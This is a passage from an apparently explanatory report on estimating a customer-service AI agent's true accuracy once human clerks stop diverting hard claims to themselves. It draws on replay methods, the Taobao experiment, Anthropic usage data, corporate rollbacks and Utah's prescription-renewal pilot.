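| A | 60% | 97.0% |
| B | 70% | 95.5% |
| C | 80% | 94.0% |
| D | 90% | 92.5% |

Accuracy falls by 1.5 points for each additional ten points of coverage. If that trend continues until the agent handles every case, its accuracy would be 91.0%, which is the estimate for the full mix.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) developed this method in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* for New York City's bail courts, where judges decide whether defendants go free before trial. They needed the share of all defendants who would miss a court date or be arrested again if released, but they could observe this misconduct only among defendants whom judges had released. If cases reach judges more or less at random, the misconduct rate among defendants released by a "supremely lenient" judge, who releases nearly everyone, is close to the average for all defendants. No such judge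 existed, so they plotted misconduct against release rates for 268 judges and extended the curve to a release rate of 100%.

Random assignment makes the supervisors comparable. If supervisor D works the quiet morning shift and gets the plain claims, her figures reflect her shift more than her trust in the agent. Arnold and colleagues compared judges only within the same court and period, and checked that lenient judges didn't receive noticeably different defendants. The retailer should likewise compare supervisors only within the same shift and check that they receive similar claims. It also has to ensure that supervisors influence the agent's results only by choosing its claims. A supervisor who quietly corrects drafts would make the agent look better at her level of coverage, and the line would give the wrong estimate for the full mix.

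The estimate also depends on the shape of the curve. In Arnold and colleagues' data, a straight line gave misconduct rates of 33.8% for white defendants and 40.0% for Black defendants. A quadratic curve gave 31.9% and 39.4%, and a more flexible local fit gave 34.6% and 43.6%. The curves were similar across most of the judges and differed mainly at the end, where there were few judges. In the paper's simple model, the line is straight if judges' skill at predicting misconduct is unrelated to how many defendants they release. The retailer might well not meet this condition, since a clerk who knows the agent's weaknesses may be able to leave more claims to it.

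The retailer's own line can't be straight everywhere, because it reaches 100% accuracy at 40% coverage. It also implies that the agent would get 77.5% of the last tenth of claims right, the ones that even supervisor D kept. If the agent would get only half of them right, full-mix accuracy would be 88.3%, and no supervisor's record would show the shortfall. Random error adds to the uncertainty. With 1,000 claims a week, the 91.0% estimate has a margin of about four points either way after one week and about one point after thirteen.

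Supervisor D's record is useful even without the line. Her claims are a random sample of intake and she diverted only 10% of them, so the worst-case bounds for her alone are 83.3% and 93.3%, much narrower than the retailer's 72.0% and 96.5%. Her record also helps with a more modest plan, in which the retailer could ask all four supervisors to leave 90% of claims to the agent. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) reuses the New York data to study a similar quota, under which the stricter 90% of judges would have to match the release rate of the most lenient 10%. The retailer's plan needs no extrapolation beyond what D has already done, and accuracy should be near 92.5% if the other supervisors keep the same sorts of claims as she does.

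### Shadow replay of diverted claims

Shadow replay measures the agent's accuracy on diverted claims, whereas the methods so far infer it from claims the agent handled. The retailer runs the agent on a claim that a clerk kept, stops its output from taking effect and grades the result. This supplies the one figure missing from the earlier formula for full-mix accuracy.

Suppose the analyst draws 100 of the 245 diverted claims at random and the agent gets 74 of them right. The estimate is 0.755 × 95.4% + 0.245 × 74% = 90.1%, plus or minus about 2.4 points. It doesn't depend on why clerks kept the claims, and it includes the claims above $250 that weighting couldn't cover. Replaying 100 claims therefore improves the estimate more than another year of supervised operation with the same clerks would.

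The sample has to be drawn from all diverted claims, including those diverted by a written rule and those that clerks settled by phone. If an analyst asks clerks to forward some of the claims they kept, the clerks will send the memorable ones. The pool also has to include claims with missing photographs or incomplete records. These are awkward to replay and probably harder than average, so dropping them would bring back the problem that the replay was meant to solve.

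The agent should have the same information it would have had when the claim arrived. If the order is already marked "refunded", the agent may refuse the claim as a duplicate, and if the clerk's notes are still attached, it can copy her conclusion. Running the replay within minutes of the diversion avoids most of these problems. Otherwise the retailer needs a copy of its systems as they stood at that moment, in which the agent can look up records and issue simulated refunds. The retailer should also run the replay with the version it intends to promote, since results for an older one may no longer apply.

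To check the set-up, the retailer can replay some claims that the agent handled live. If the agent got 95% of those right live and gets about 95% right in the replay, the copy is probably faithful. If it gets 85%, the likely cause is a missing tool or a stale record, which would also make the results on the diverted claims too low. A few individual results will change from run to run even if the copy is faithful.

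### Grading the replays

A grader who knows that the agent made a decision may judge it more strictly, or more forgivingly, than she would a colleague's. The clerk who kept a claim also has a reason to find fault, since a good result would suggest that she didn't need to keep it. The analyst can put the agent's and the clerk's decisions into the same plain format, mix them with some of the claims that the agent handled live, and give them to someone who worked on none of them. Including live claims puts the replay accuracy and the measured accuracy on the same scale, and will show whether the quality team that produced the 95.4% was more lenient than the blind graders. Two people should grade some of the same claims independently, because it makes little sense to hold the agent to a standard that the graders don't agree on.

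The agent's actions matter as much as its decisions. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that outcomes alone can't support a decision to deploy, because only the logs show how the agent reached them. In a replay, the agent might reach the right refund after opening another customer's account, or after an error stopped it from paying twice. A grader who sees only the final sum would pass both. The difference can be large, judging by the Salesforce tests described earlier, where grading replies alone raised success rates by more than ten points.

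How often the agent agrees with the clerk is only a rough substitute for grading, because the clerk can be wrong too. The agent's true accuracy can differ from the agreement rate, in either direction, by as much as the clerk's error rate. The clerks in the example settle 95% of ambiguous claims correctly and 90% of high-value ones. If the agent agrees with them on 77% of the ambiguous claims they kept, its accuracy on those is between 72% and 82%. If it agrees with them on 61% of the high-value claims, its accuracy on those is between 51% and 71%. Over all intake, the clerks' errors on the 245 claims can shift the estimate by about 1.5 points either way.

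Some of the clerks' errors never come to light. Eisemann and colleagues point out that in retrospective studies of mammography, nobody usually knows whether women flagged only by the AI had cancer, because no doctor recalled them for tests. At the retailer, the agent may refuse a replayed claim as fraudulent when a clerk had paid it weeks before. Nobody investigated the claim, and the customer had no reason to complain. A simple comparison with the clerk's decision would count the agent's refusal as an error, even though it may have been the better decision.

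An expert should settle the disagreements between the agent and the clerk and also check a random sample of their agreements. Many companies would ask the expert to settle only the disagreements, which saves time but favours the agent, because the expert can overturn a result that counted against it and never looks at one that counted for it. If both the agent and the clerk miss an exception in the returns policy, for instance, the agent's decision is counted as correct. The expert should check agreements on the diverted claims themselves. Rambachan and colleagues show how to use an imperfect stand-in for the true outcome by assuming that it is as reliable on unobserved cases as on observed ones, but a clerk's decision is probably least reliable on the claims she found hard.

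### Conversations that cannot be replayed

A claim that arrives complete, with a form, an order number and photographs, is easy to replay. A chat is harder because the customer's recorded replies answer the clerk's questions, and the agent might ask different ones. For example, the clerk might have asked whether the lining was torn when the customer opened the parcel, while the agent asks for a third photograph. The record has no answer to that request, and using her original reply would make her seem to ignore it.

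Often the retailer can still replay part of the conversation. The analyst gives the agent the chat up to the clerk's first decision, and a grader judges only the next step. If the agent asks for something the customer later supplied, the analyst can provide it and continue. This tests whether the agent understands the policy and chooses sensible actions. It can't show whether an annoyed customer would have stayed in the chat to answer, and it can miss a conversation that goes wrong through a series of steps that each look reasonable.

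A language model can also play the customer, as in the benchmarks, but the result then depends on which model is used. Chen and colleagues found that changing the simulated customer changed the same agent's success rate on retail requests by 19 points. That is larger than any overstatement the retailer is trying to measure, so simulated chats are better for finding failures than for estimating accuracy. The retailer could test its simulated customer on chats that the agent handled live and discard it if simulated and live accuracy differ.

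The remaining conversations can be treated as unknown. Suppose 60 of the 245 diverted claims were phone calls or long chats, and the agent gets 74% of the other 185 right in replay. Full-mix accuracy is then between 85.7%, if the agent would get all 60 wrong, and 91.7%, if it would get them all right. This range is much narrower than the original bounds, but the missing conversations still leave six percentage points of uncertainty. To learn about them, the retailer would need real customers to answer the agent, so the strongest check is a random sample of live cases that the agent handles without supervision.

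### Spending a limited replay budget

Rerunning the agent costs little, but grading takes an expert's time, especially on high-value claims. The retailer may therefore want to replay some kinds of claim more often than others. It can do this safely if it decides each claim's chance of replay in advance, records that chance, and draws claims at random using those chances.

Khosravi and Huo (2026) give a formula for the correction in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*. The formula adds up the predictions for all the diverted claims. For each claim the analyst replays, it then adds the difference between the result and the prediction, divided by that claim's chance of replay. Suppose the retailer predicts from the reweighted figures that the agent would get 85% of the 120 diverted ambiguous claims right, or 102 claims. It gives each claim a one-in-two chance of replay and ends up replaying 60. The agent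 gets 46 right, five fewer than the predicted 51. Dividing that shortfall by one half doubles it to ten, so the estimate falls from 102 to 92 out of 120, or 77%. This is inverse-probability weighting again, but here the retailer sets the probabilities itself and doesn't have to guess how clerks choose. A poor prediction makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. Every diverted claim must have some chance of replay, because otherwise the retailer would recreate the problem with the $250 rule.

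The paper's main question is how to set each claim's chance of replay when a company wants to know whether people working with an AI do better than either would alone. That chance should rise with the square root of how hard the claim's result is to predict and fall with the square root of the replay's cost. Other things being equal, a claim that takes four times as long to grade gets half the chance. The rule also gives more replays to whichever comparison, with the person alone or with the agent alone, is harder to settle. In simulations where one comparison was clearly harder, 77.1% of runs using the rule correctly showed that the team beat both, against 65.1% with Neyman allocation, the standard method, which samples more where results vary more. When the two comparisons were equally hard, the rule did worse, at 39.1% against 44.4%.

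Khosravi and Huo also reanalysed data in which doctors judged the same chest X-rays or skin images with and without AI. In all six settings, doctors with AI did better than doctors alone but worse than the AI alone. In a coding benchmark, the agent alone passed 0.67% of tasks, people alone 18.89% and the two together 31.11%. These were studies and tests, not deployments, and they measured different things. But they show that a team's results can reveal little about how the agent performs alone, so replays for a promotion decision are best used to compare the two.

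The retailer should allocate replays according to what it wants to estimate. For estimating accuracy, Neyman allocation would divide 100 replays into about 6 routine, 50 ambiguous and 44 high-value claims. For estimating the weekly cost of errors, it would put 95 of the 100 on high-value claims, but clerks divert only 90 of those, so the retailer should replay all 90.

Testing an agent on the claims that look hardest finds many failures but gives a poor estimate of its accuracy. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compared fourteen ways of picking a subset of tasks from ten agent benchmarks. In a set of 500 software repairs, the 100 that a language model rated hardest exposed about 53 failures for the typical agent, nearly twice as many as 100 random ones. But when the model rated several aspects of difficulty separately and the researchers picked tasks by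 the total, the subset's success rate was off by 25.8 points, compared with 3.3 for random picks.

Their best method for estimating success rates, which they call Category Partition, groups tasks by recorded features and takes one from each group in turn. For one agent, running only 100 of the 500 repairs cut the cost from $225 to $47, with an error of 0.8 points. The method had the lowest error on five of the ten benchmarks, but on the airline benchmark, where agents deal with customers, its error was 13.0 points, compared with 10.8 for random sampling. The researchers ran only ten of that benchmark's 50 tasks, which is too few for a precise estimate however the tasks are chosen. The retailer can keep most of the benefit by drawing cases at random within each segment and recording each case's chance of selection, which also lets it calculate a valid margin of error.

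People can also spend less time grading if they check only some parts of each claim. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) split the assessment of conference papers into ten aspects and asked which of them need a human judgment once an AI has rated all ten. Predictions that used human ratings on three well-chosen aspects matched those that used human ratings on all ten. The human ratings came from existing reviews, so the study only simulated asking experts. At the retailer, a person might have to judge whether the photograph shows a torn lining, while software checks the sum and the account. The retailer should have a person grade everything for the first few dozen replays to see which checks it can leave to software.

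### Choosing a method

The calculations from existing records cost almost nothing, so a retailer can run them before it decides how many claims to replay.

| Method | Data needed | What it assumes | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting by segment | Intake counts and the agent's accuracy in each segment | Within a segment, clerks keep claims that are no harder for the agent | As a first estimate, when every segment has enough handled claims |
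| Inverse-probability weighting | Arrival features and the route of every claim | The same, given all recorded features, and every kind of claim sometimes reaches the agent | When many features affect the routing and no rule removes a whole type of claim |
| Overlap weighting | The same | The same, but only for claims that could have gone either way | To compare two ways of working; not to predict accuracy after promotion |
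| Worst-case bounds | Coverage and measured accuracy | Nothing about the diverted claims | To rule out promotion, or to approve it for segments with very high coverage |
| Sensitivity analysis | The reweighted estimate | A chosen limit on how much worse the agent does on diverted claims | When the decision depends on difficulty that no field records |
| Extrapolation across supervisors | Coverage and accuracy for each supervisor | Claims reach supervisors at random, supervisors affect results only by choosing claims, and the curve keeps its shape | When supervisors differ a lot and at least one diverts very little |
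| Shadow replay | A random sample of diverted claims, a safe copy of the systems and blind graders | The replay resembles the live case, and the graders are right | Before any promotion that gives the agent claims which clerks or rules now divert |

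## What is known about performance once the routing stops

All the estimates so far predict what would happen if clerks stopped choosing claims. The direct way to check them is to study one agent before and after clerks stop, keeping its instructions, tools, graders and grading standard the same. The study would report accuracy on the agent's claims before the change, on all intake afterwards, and separately on the kinds of claim that clerks used to keep.

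A random split would be better still. The retailer could process half of its claims under the old arrangement and send the other half straight to the agent, so that a busy season or a new product would affect both halves equally. It would need about 760 graded claims in each half, or roughly two weeks' work, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 95.4% to 91.9%.

No company or research group appears to have published a study of either kind. Companies handle enough claims to run one, but they likely haven't published any because they change several things at once when they promote an agent, including the version and the amount of grading, and because a company that found a large drop would have little reason to publish it. The existing evidence is indirect.

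A company can come close to the direct test without ending supervision if the agent works on every case first and people step in only afterwards. *READY or Not* (2026) analyses this arrangement formally. After the agent finishes a case, the company accepts the result if a signal such as a confidence score is above a threshold, and otherwise sends it to a reviewer. Moving the threshold doesn't change the work the agent has already done, so the company can grade that work on both the accepted and the reviewed cases.

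Suppose two agents each get 900 of 1,000 claims right, and the retailer sends the 200 lowest-scoring claims to clerks. One agent's scores predict its errors well, so 80 of its 100 errors go to clerks, and it is right on 97.5% of the 800 accepted claims. The other agent's scores don't predict its errors at all, so only 20 go to clerks, and it is right on 90% of the accepted claims. If the retailer stops the reviews, both agents get 90% right, which is a drop of 7.5 percentage points for the first and no change for the second. The review threshold also affects the clerks' accuracy. *READY or Not* points out that a more selective rule may send people harder cases, so clerks who review 50 claims instead of 200 may look worse even if their skill hasn't changed.

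### Alibaba's agent and its standard chats

The most detailed evidence from a working business is the Taobao experiment. For 17 days from August 15, 2024, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised Alibaba's agent while 345 others handled every chat themselves. Wang and colleagues compared how the two groups' results changed from the preceding two weeks, when neither group had the agent. Alibaba labelled which chats in both groups were eligible for the agent, so the researchers could compare the agent's chats with similar ones that people handled. Of the 680,676 chats in the data, only 39,432 (5.8%) were eligible.

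| Chats | Number | Duration | Repeat contacts within seven days (percentage points) | Rating (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 680,676 | −3.1% | +0.3 (n.s.) | +0.055 (n.s.) |
| Not eligible for the agent | 641,244 | −1.8% | +0.2 (n.s.) | +0.091 |
| Eligible for the agent | 39,432 | −15.5% | +2.3 (n.s.) | −0.412 |
| Agent finished alone | 3,874 | −47.6% | −0.6 (n.s.) | −0.858 |
| Worker took over on her own judgment | 1,362 | +10.0% | −3.2 (n.s.) | −0.524 |
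| Algorithm detected a problem beyond the agent | 4,879 | +21.0% | +0.4 (n.s.) | −0.007 (n.s.) |
| Algorithm detected a frustrated customer | 954 | +50.4% | +6.0 | −0.928 |

"n.s." marks differences that are not statistically significant at the 5% level. The durations differ from the published ones because the researchers modelled the logarithm of duration and read the coefficients directly as percentages, which is accurate only for small changes. For chats the agent finished alone, they report a 64.6% time saving, but the coefficient corresponds to about 48%.

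Across all chats, the agent saved a little time and left quality about the same, but this average combines a large fall in ratings on eligible chats with a small rise on the others. Supervisors switched away from their other customers less often, probably because the agent had taken some of their work, and those customers gave better ratings. If both effects stayed the same as the agent's share grew, average ratings would start to fall once it handled about 18% of chats. The effects would probably change, but a manager who looked only at the average for the whole desk would miss the problem until the agent's share was much larger.

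The results don't rule out a rise in repeat contacts. For eligible chats, the estimated rate was 2.3 points higher with the agent (95% confidence interval about −0.6 to 5.2). When Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis by hour instead of by day, they found a rise of 2.5 points that chance would rarely produce. A rise of two or three points would be modest, since 43% of all chats led to another contact.

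The last four rows of the table are weaker evidence than the first three because they don't rest on random assignment alone. The researchers sorted the agent's chats by how they had ended, then matched each with a chat that a person had handled from start to finish, using facts such as the type of issue, the tone of the first message and the worker's past ratings. But nobody can tell at the start which chats will go smoothly. The 3,874 chats that the agent finished alone by definition set off no alarm, while some of the matched human chats must have turned awkward partway through. The comparison therefore favours the agent, yet its ratings were still 0.858 points lower.

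### Why these results can't give full-mix accuracy

Alibaba never gave its agent the other 94% of chats, but the published counts show how different those chats were. The next table shows the mix of issues among all chats and among the 11,069 matched chats that the agent started. The last column is approximate because it is calculated from each issue's share in the four groups of agent chats.

| Issue | Share of all chats | Share of the agent's chats | Agent finished without help |
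|---|---|---|---|
| After-sales | 47% | 12% | 8% |
| Payment | 7% | 55% | 46% |
| Promotions | 6% | 15% | 25% |
| "Long-tail" issues | 5% | 5% | 62% |
| Shipping, risk and complaints | 25% | 5% | 5% |
| Everything else | 10% | 6% | 12% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 35% |

Payment questions made up 7% of all chats but more than half of the agent's. The agent received about one in fifty chats about after-sales issues, the largest category, and finished few of those alone.

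Reweighting these figures by the mix of all chats, as described for the retailer's segments, lowers the share the agent would finish without help from 35% to about 14%. Even 14% is probably too high, because the eligible after-sales chats were the standard ones and the rest were presumably harder. The figure also measures whether the agent finished a chat, not whether it gave the right answer. Still, this is one of the few calculations that can show with real cases how much an easy mix raises an agent's results, here by more than 20 points.

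Even for standard chats, the experiment can't show how the agent would do alone, because workers took over from it in 7,195 of the 11,069 chats and their work affected the outcomes. Nearly half of the chats that Alibaba had judged standard on arrival went beyond the agent's abilities before they ended, often because the customer's request had changed. A company that promotes an agent only for its "safe" segment should expect some cases to leave that segment partway through, after staff have stopped monitoring them.

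Two features of the experiment make its results hard to apply elsewhere. Workers received the same pay for an eligible chat whether the agent or a person handled it, so taking over a chat meant more work for no extra pay. Clerks who are held responsible for the agent's mistakes would probably step in more often. The agent also ran on a language model from 2024, and newer models would probably finish more of the chats. Alibaba gave the agent to all its workers on September 1, 2024, the day after the experiment ended, but Wang and colleagues report no results from the wider rollout.

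Salesforce instead limited its customer service agent by number of users. In the first week of a four-week rollout, it gave the agent to 10% of logged-in users, which produced fewer than 150 conversations for staff to read by hand. If those users resemble the rest, the agent meets nearly the full range of problems from the start, though in fewer conversations. Customers who log in may, however, have different problems from those who don't. An agent that got 90% of 150 conversations right would have a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, so staff could find serious failures in the first week but could hardly confirm that the agent meets a 90% standard. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't compare accuracy before and after a change in routing.

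### Tasks that users choose and tasks that researchers assign

Anthropic made a different sort of comparison, between one model's performance on tasks that researchers assigned and on tasks that its users chose. For its January 2026 report on how people use Claude, Anthropic sampled a million conversations on Claude.ai, its chat service, and a million requests through its API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software. The samples are from November 2025, when the model was mostly Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude read the transcripts, judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long a person would have needed to do it alone. Anthropic then averaged the results by type of work and fitted a line to find the length of task at which Claude succeeded half the time.

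| Setting | Who chose the tasks | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| METR's software engineering tests | METR | About 2 hours |
| Anthropic's API | Mostly companies, for work they wanted to automate | About 3.5 hours |
| Claude.ai | Individual users, who could correct Claude as it went | About 19 hours |

Anthropic gives two reasons for the differences. Users of Claude.ai can break a job into steps and correct the model after each one. They also choose which tasks to bring, and may avoid those they expect the model to fail. If they do, this is a form of diversion, and observed success rates overstate how well the model would do on the full range of tasks. METR's tests don't have this problem because every model gets the same tasks.

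The 19-hour figure is an extrapolation along the fitted line, and the average task on Claude.ai would take a person only about three hours. Success rates show the size of the gap better than hours do. On a two-hour task, METR puts the model's success rate at 50%, while Anthropic's lines imply roughly 55% on the API and the high 60s on Claude.ai. That gap of 5 to 18 points is within the range of overstatements calculated earlier from benchmark tasks.

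Selection almost certainly contributes to the gap between 2 and 3.5 hours, but nobody has measured its share. Step-by-step correction may also contribute, even though Anthropic could analyse each API request only as a single exchange. A request may be one step in a longer job that the customer's software has already divided up, in which case Claude judged the step and not the job. The tasks differ too, since METR tests only software work, whereas about half of the API requests fall outside computing and mathematics. Claude also assessed its own work on the API requests, which METR doesn't ask the model to do.

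Press reports can leave out the role of task selection. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* attributes the long tasks on Claude.ai to users' ability to correct and iterate, and doesn't mention that users choose the tasks. A manager who read only that article might conclude that a clerk's corrections fully explain an agent's performance, and that a better agent needing fewer corrections could safely take the whole queue.

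Selection can also hide an improvement. Anthropic warns that a better model might not show longer task lengths in this sort of data, because users may give it harder work. Suppose a new version of the retailer's agent gets 88% of ambiguous claims right, up from 85%, and the clerks notice and pass it 180 of them a week instead of 80. Its measured accuracy falls from 95.4% to 94.8%, even though its full-mix accuracy has risen from 91.9% to 92.5%.

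Users' knowledge also matters. In its next report, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had used Claude for longer attempted higher-value tasks and were more likely to succeed at them. They may write better instructions or have a better sense of which tasks will work. Similarly, a clerk who has worked with the agent for three months might add a line to a claim explaining what the customer wants. Once claims go straight to the agent, nobody adds that line, so the agent could do worse even on the kinds of claim it already handled.

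All these figures describe a model from late 2025. Soon after collecting the data, Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, whose time horizon METR estimated at about five hours. The comparison suggests that selection was at work, but it isn't a good guide to what agents can do now.

### Companies that changed course

Some companies have publicly reversed their plans to automate customer service, but published accounts mostly give causes other than a drop in accuracy once the hard cases reached the AI.

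Klarna, a Swedish payments company, had claimed that its chatbot did the work of 700 human agents. In May 2025, Ivanova (2025) reported in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* that the company was recruiting so that customers could always reach a person. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the weight Klarna had given to cost had led to "lower quality". He didn't say whether the chatbot's answers had become worse, the remaining human support had suffered or customers had trouble reaching a person. His next remark was about investing in human support, which suggests that he was not thinking only of the chatbot. March (2025), in *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, also read his remarks as a warning that too much focus on cutting costs can lower quality, and reported that he had since clarified them. Klarna told Fortune that it was "very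 much still AI-first", and at that point it had only two people working under a new freelance scheme.

Klarna also kept sending cases to people. According to heise online's *After AI offensive*, several thousand human customer service agents remained available throughout. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested the chatbot in 2024, found that it recited documentation accurately and quickly passed him to a person. He described it as a filter in front of customer support. A chatbot used this way handles the easy questions, so Klarna's experience can't show how an agent performs when it handles every question.

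Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, an article about the Taobao experiment, states that Klarna brought people back because its agents struggled with nuanced conversations and complex problems. This may well be true, but the article cites no statement from Klarna, and Siemiatkowski's own explanation was cost. Even if the article is right, a case-mix effect would also require that the agents' earlier record came from easier cases than the ones they later received, and nobody has published Klarna's figures for either set.

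McDonald's is a less familiar comparison than Klarna but perhaps a closer one. It tried an AI system for taking drive-through orders for three years before ending the effort. A drive-through takes orders from whoever arrives, so the system probably handled something closer to the full mix of cases than Klarna's chatbot did, although employees could presumably step in. Ivanova lists some of the system's mistakes, such as an order for 260 Chicken McNuggets and an attempt to add bacon to ice cream, but she gives no accuracy figures and doesn't connect the decision to end the trial to a change in the orders. She also mentions Air Canada, whose chatbot invented a refund policy and cost the airline $880. Explaining a refund policy is routine customer service, so an agent can also fail on cases that staff wouldn't think to keep from it.

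In a survey reported in ITPro's *AI agents aren't cutting it in customer service*, 74% of more than 2,500 business leaders said they had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing AI agent. The main reasons were concern about exposing customer data (31%), invented answers or harm to the brand (22%) and a lack of auditable records (16%). Case mix isn't among the reasons ITPro lists. Some invented answers might have come from difficult cases that clerks used to keep, but the survey doesn't record how the agents came to handle the cases they got wrong.

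Sinch, which sells communications technology to businesses, commissioned the survey. Its product chief used the results to argue that communications infrastructure should provide more of the safety systems that companies now build themselves. The percentages may be accurate, but a vendor has reasons to ask about problems its products address. Companies that said their safeguards were fully mature reported a higher rollback rate than average, 81%, which Sinch attributes to better monitoring. Those companies may instead have built strong safeguards after a bad incident. Either way, a rollback rate depends on how closely companies watch their agents as well as on how accurate the agents are, so it can't measure accuracy before and after promotion.

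In some companies the routing may never stop. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people interviewed at 58 companies that use Claude reported few layoffs but less hiring, and said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around AI. Cawley (2026), in *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks*, covers the interviews under a headline about moving people onto work that AI can't yet do. The sample leaves out companies that gave up on Claude, so it probably favours arrangements that lasted. While work is divided this way, a company doesn't need to know how its agent would do on the cases it gives to people.

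## Deciding on promotion and reading the first weeks

The retailer can't learn from any published study how far its agent's accuracy will fall once clerks stop choosing which claims it handles, so the manager has to decide from her own logs and replays. She has options besides approving or refusing promotion. In the figures below, the agent performs as the replay predicted, with an accuracy of 97% on all routine claims, 80% on ambiguous ones and 62% on high-value ones, or 90.1% overall.

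### Four options

| Option | Claims the agent settles alone each week | Its accuracy | Weekly cost of all errors, including clerks' | Clerk hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote on all of intake | 1,000 | 90.1% | $199,000 | 0 |
| Promote on routine claims only | 700 | 97.0% | $53,000 | 83 |
| Turn the clerks' habits into a written rule and keep it | 790 | 95.4% | $65,000 | 60 |
| End diversion but keep reviewing | 0 (it drafts all 1,000) | 90.1% before review | $55,000 | 86 |

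The table uses the clerks' accuracy and handling times assumed earlier. In the last row, a clerk checks each draft in four minutes, catches four out of five errors and redoes those claims.

Promoting the agent on all of intake makes sense if mistakes are cheap and easy to undo, or if the agent already handles nearly everything. Neither is true of the retailer, where high-value claims account for $190,000 of the $199,000.

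Routine claims are a much safer place to start, since even the worst-case estimate of the agent's accuracy on them was 92%. But clerks would then have to take all the other claims, including 90 that the agent handles today. Some claims that look routine on arrival will also turn into disputes, as many of Alibaba's standard chats did, so the agent needs a way to hand a claim over partway through.

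The retailer could instead write down what its clerks already do. If the interviews show that they keep claims with blurred photographs and claims from customers who have complained before, the system can send both kinds to a clerk automatically. The agent's record then covers the kinds of claims it will get after promotion, as far as the rule matches the clerks' habits. The rule also appears in the log, and a manager can loosen it one step at a time. However, the rule also copies the clerks' mistakes. The agent keeps its ten high-value claims a week, and its three errors on them cost $15,000. Clerks would lose about $5,000 on the same claims, and this difference is the main reason the option costs more than promoting the agent on routine claims only.

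Ending diversion while review continues is the only option that tests the agent on all cases before it acts alone. The agent would draft 200 high-value refunds in two weeks, instead of the 20 it would take now. The retailer has to save each draft as the agent wrote it. The main danger is that clerks with 1,000 drafts to check will start approving them without reading them. If they caught only two of every five errors, the weekly cost would rise from $55,000 to about $127,000, so a second person should probably check the high-value drafts.

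The retailer could combine these options by promoting the agent on routine claims now and having it draft the other 300 under review for a few weeks. This seems the best plan on these figures.

### What the promotion file should contain

The person who approves a promotion often sees one accuracy figure and a number of cases. For the retailer, that would be "95.4% on 755 claims". A more useful file fits on one page:

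| Segment | Intake | Handled by the agent | Coverage | Accuracy on handled claims | Diverted claims replayed | Correct in replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 700 | 665 | 95% | 97% | 14 | 14 |
| Ambiguous | 200 | 80 | 40% | 85% | 49 | 38 |
| High-value | 100 | 10 | 10% | 70% | 37 | 22 |
| All | 1,000 | 755 | 75.5% | 95.4% | 100 | 74 |

The file should include, below the table, the estimate for the full mix with its range, here 90.1% plus or minus 2.4 points, and an explanation of how the analyst reached it. The number of hard cases should appear next to the estimate. Here that is 176 ambiguous and high-value claims, 90 handled live and 86 in replay, which are the retailer's only evidence of how its agent performs on hard claims.

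The file also needs the agent's version, how the analyst counted takeovers, and a list of which routes to staff will close on promotion and which will stay open. The forecast matters most after promotion. Without it, a manager who remembers 95.4% accuracy will see 90% in the first week and think something has broken, even though the agent is performing as expected.

### The rule of three

Sometimes the record contains no errors of a particular kind. The retailer may never have caught its agent paying the wrong customer, for example. The rule of three gives the highest error rate that is still plausible after such a clean record. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives

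n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit on the error rate, p, is about 3/n after n cases without an error. Sixty error-free cases rule out an error rate above 5% with 95% confidence, and 300 rule out a rate above 1%. A single error raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the retailer would need about 95 cases to rule out a rate above 5%.

If none of 665 routine claims led to a wrong-customer payment, the upper limit on the rate of such payments is about 0.5%. With only ten clean high-value claims, the limit is about 26% (the shortcut, which is rough for small numbers, gives 30%). To rule out a 2% rate among high-value claims, the retailer needs 150 clean ones. That takes 15 weeks at ten a week, but less than two weeks if the agent drafts all high-value claims.

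The rule assumes the cases are a random sample of those the agent will face. Sixty clean claims that clerks chose to pass on are weak evidence about the claims they kept. The rule also assumes the cases are independent. Sixty claims about the same faulty batch of coats provide an amount of evidence closer to that of one case than of sixty.

The retailer also has to set the number of cases in advance. Suppose a team instead promotes the agent as soon as it gets 60 claims in a row right. An agent that gets 5% of claims wrong would do that after about 414 claims on average, so it would usually pass within days.

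### Published promotion rules that count cases

Few organisations publish their rules for letting an AI system act without prior approval. Utah has done so for a pilot that began in January 2026, in which Doctronic's AI system renews existing prescriptions for about 190 medicines, mostly for chronic conditions. *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out three stages. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a physician reviews each renewal after it has gone to the pharmacy. After that, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

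The agreement counts patients but sets no minimum for any type of medicine or for complicated cases. In principle, 250 people on common blood pressure tablets could be enough to complete the first stage. If 12 of the 250 took a blood thinner and all 12 renewals were right, the error rate for blood thinners could still be as high as about 25% by the rule of three.

Other accounts describe a stricter rule than the agreement's. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Doctronic requires physicians to review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes the pilot's design similarly. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a JAMA Health Forum commentary, says 250 patients, as the agreement does. Doctronic may have chosen to do more than the agreement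 requires.

How far the pilot has progressed depends heavily on what counts as a reviewed case. Nonalgorithmic, citing an investigation published by the Utah broadcaster KUER, reports 2,317 requests from January to September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. Counting every request as one patient would put the pilot well past the 1,250 needed for spot checks, while counting only completed renewals would put it partway through the second stage. The agreement lists medicines in at least nine drug classes, so under the stricter rule, fewer than 600 completed renewals would average under 70 per class, far short of 250.

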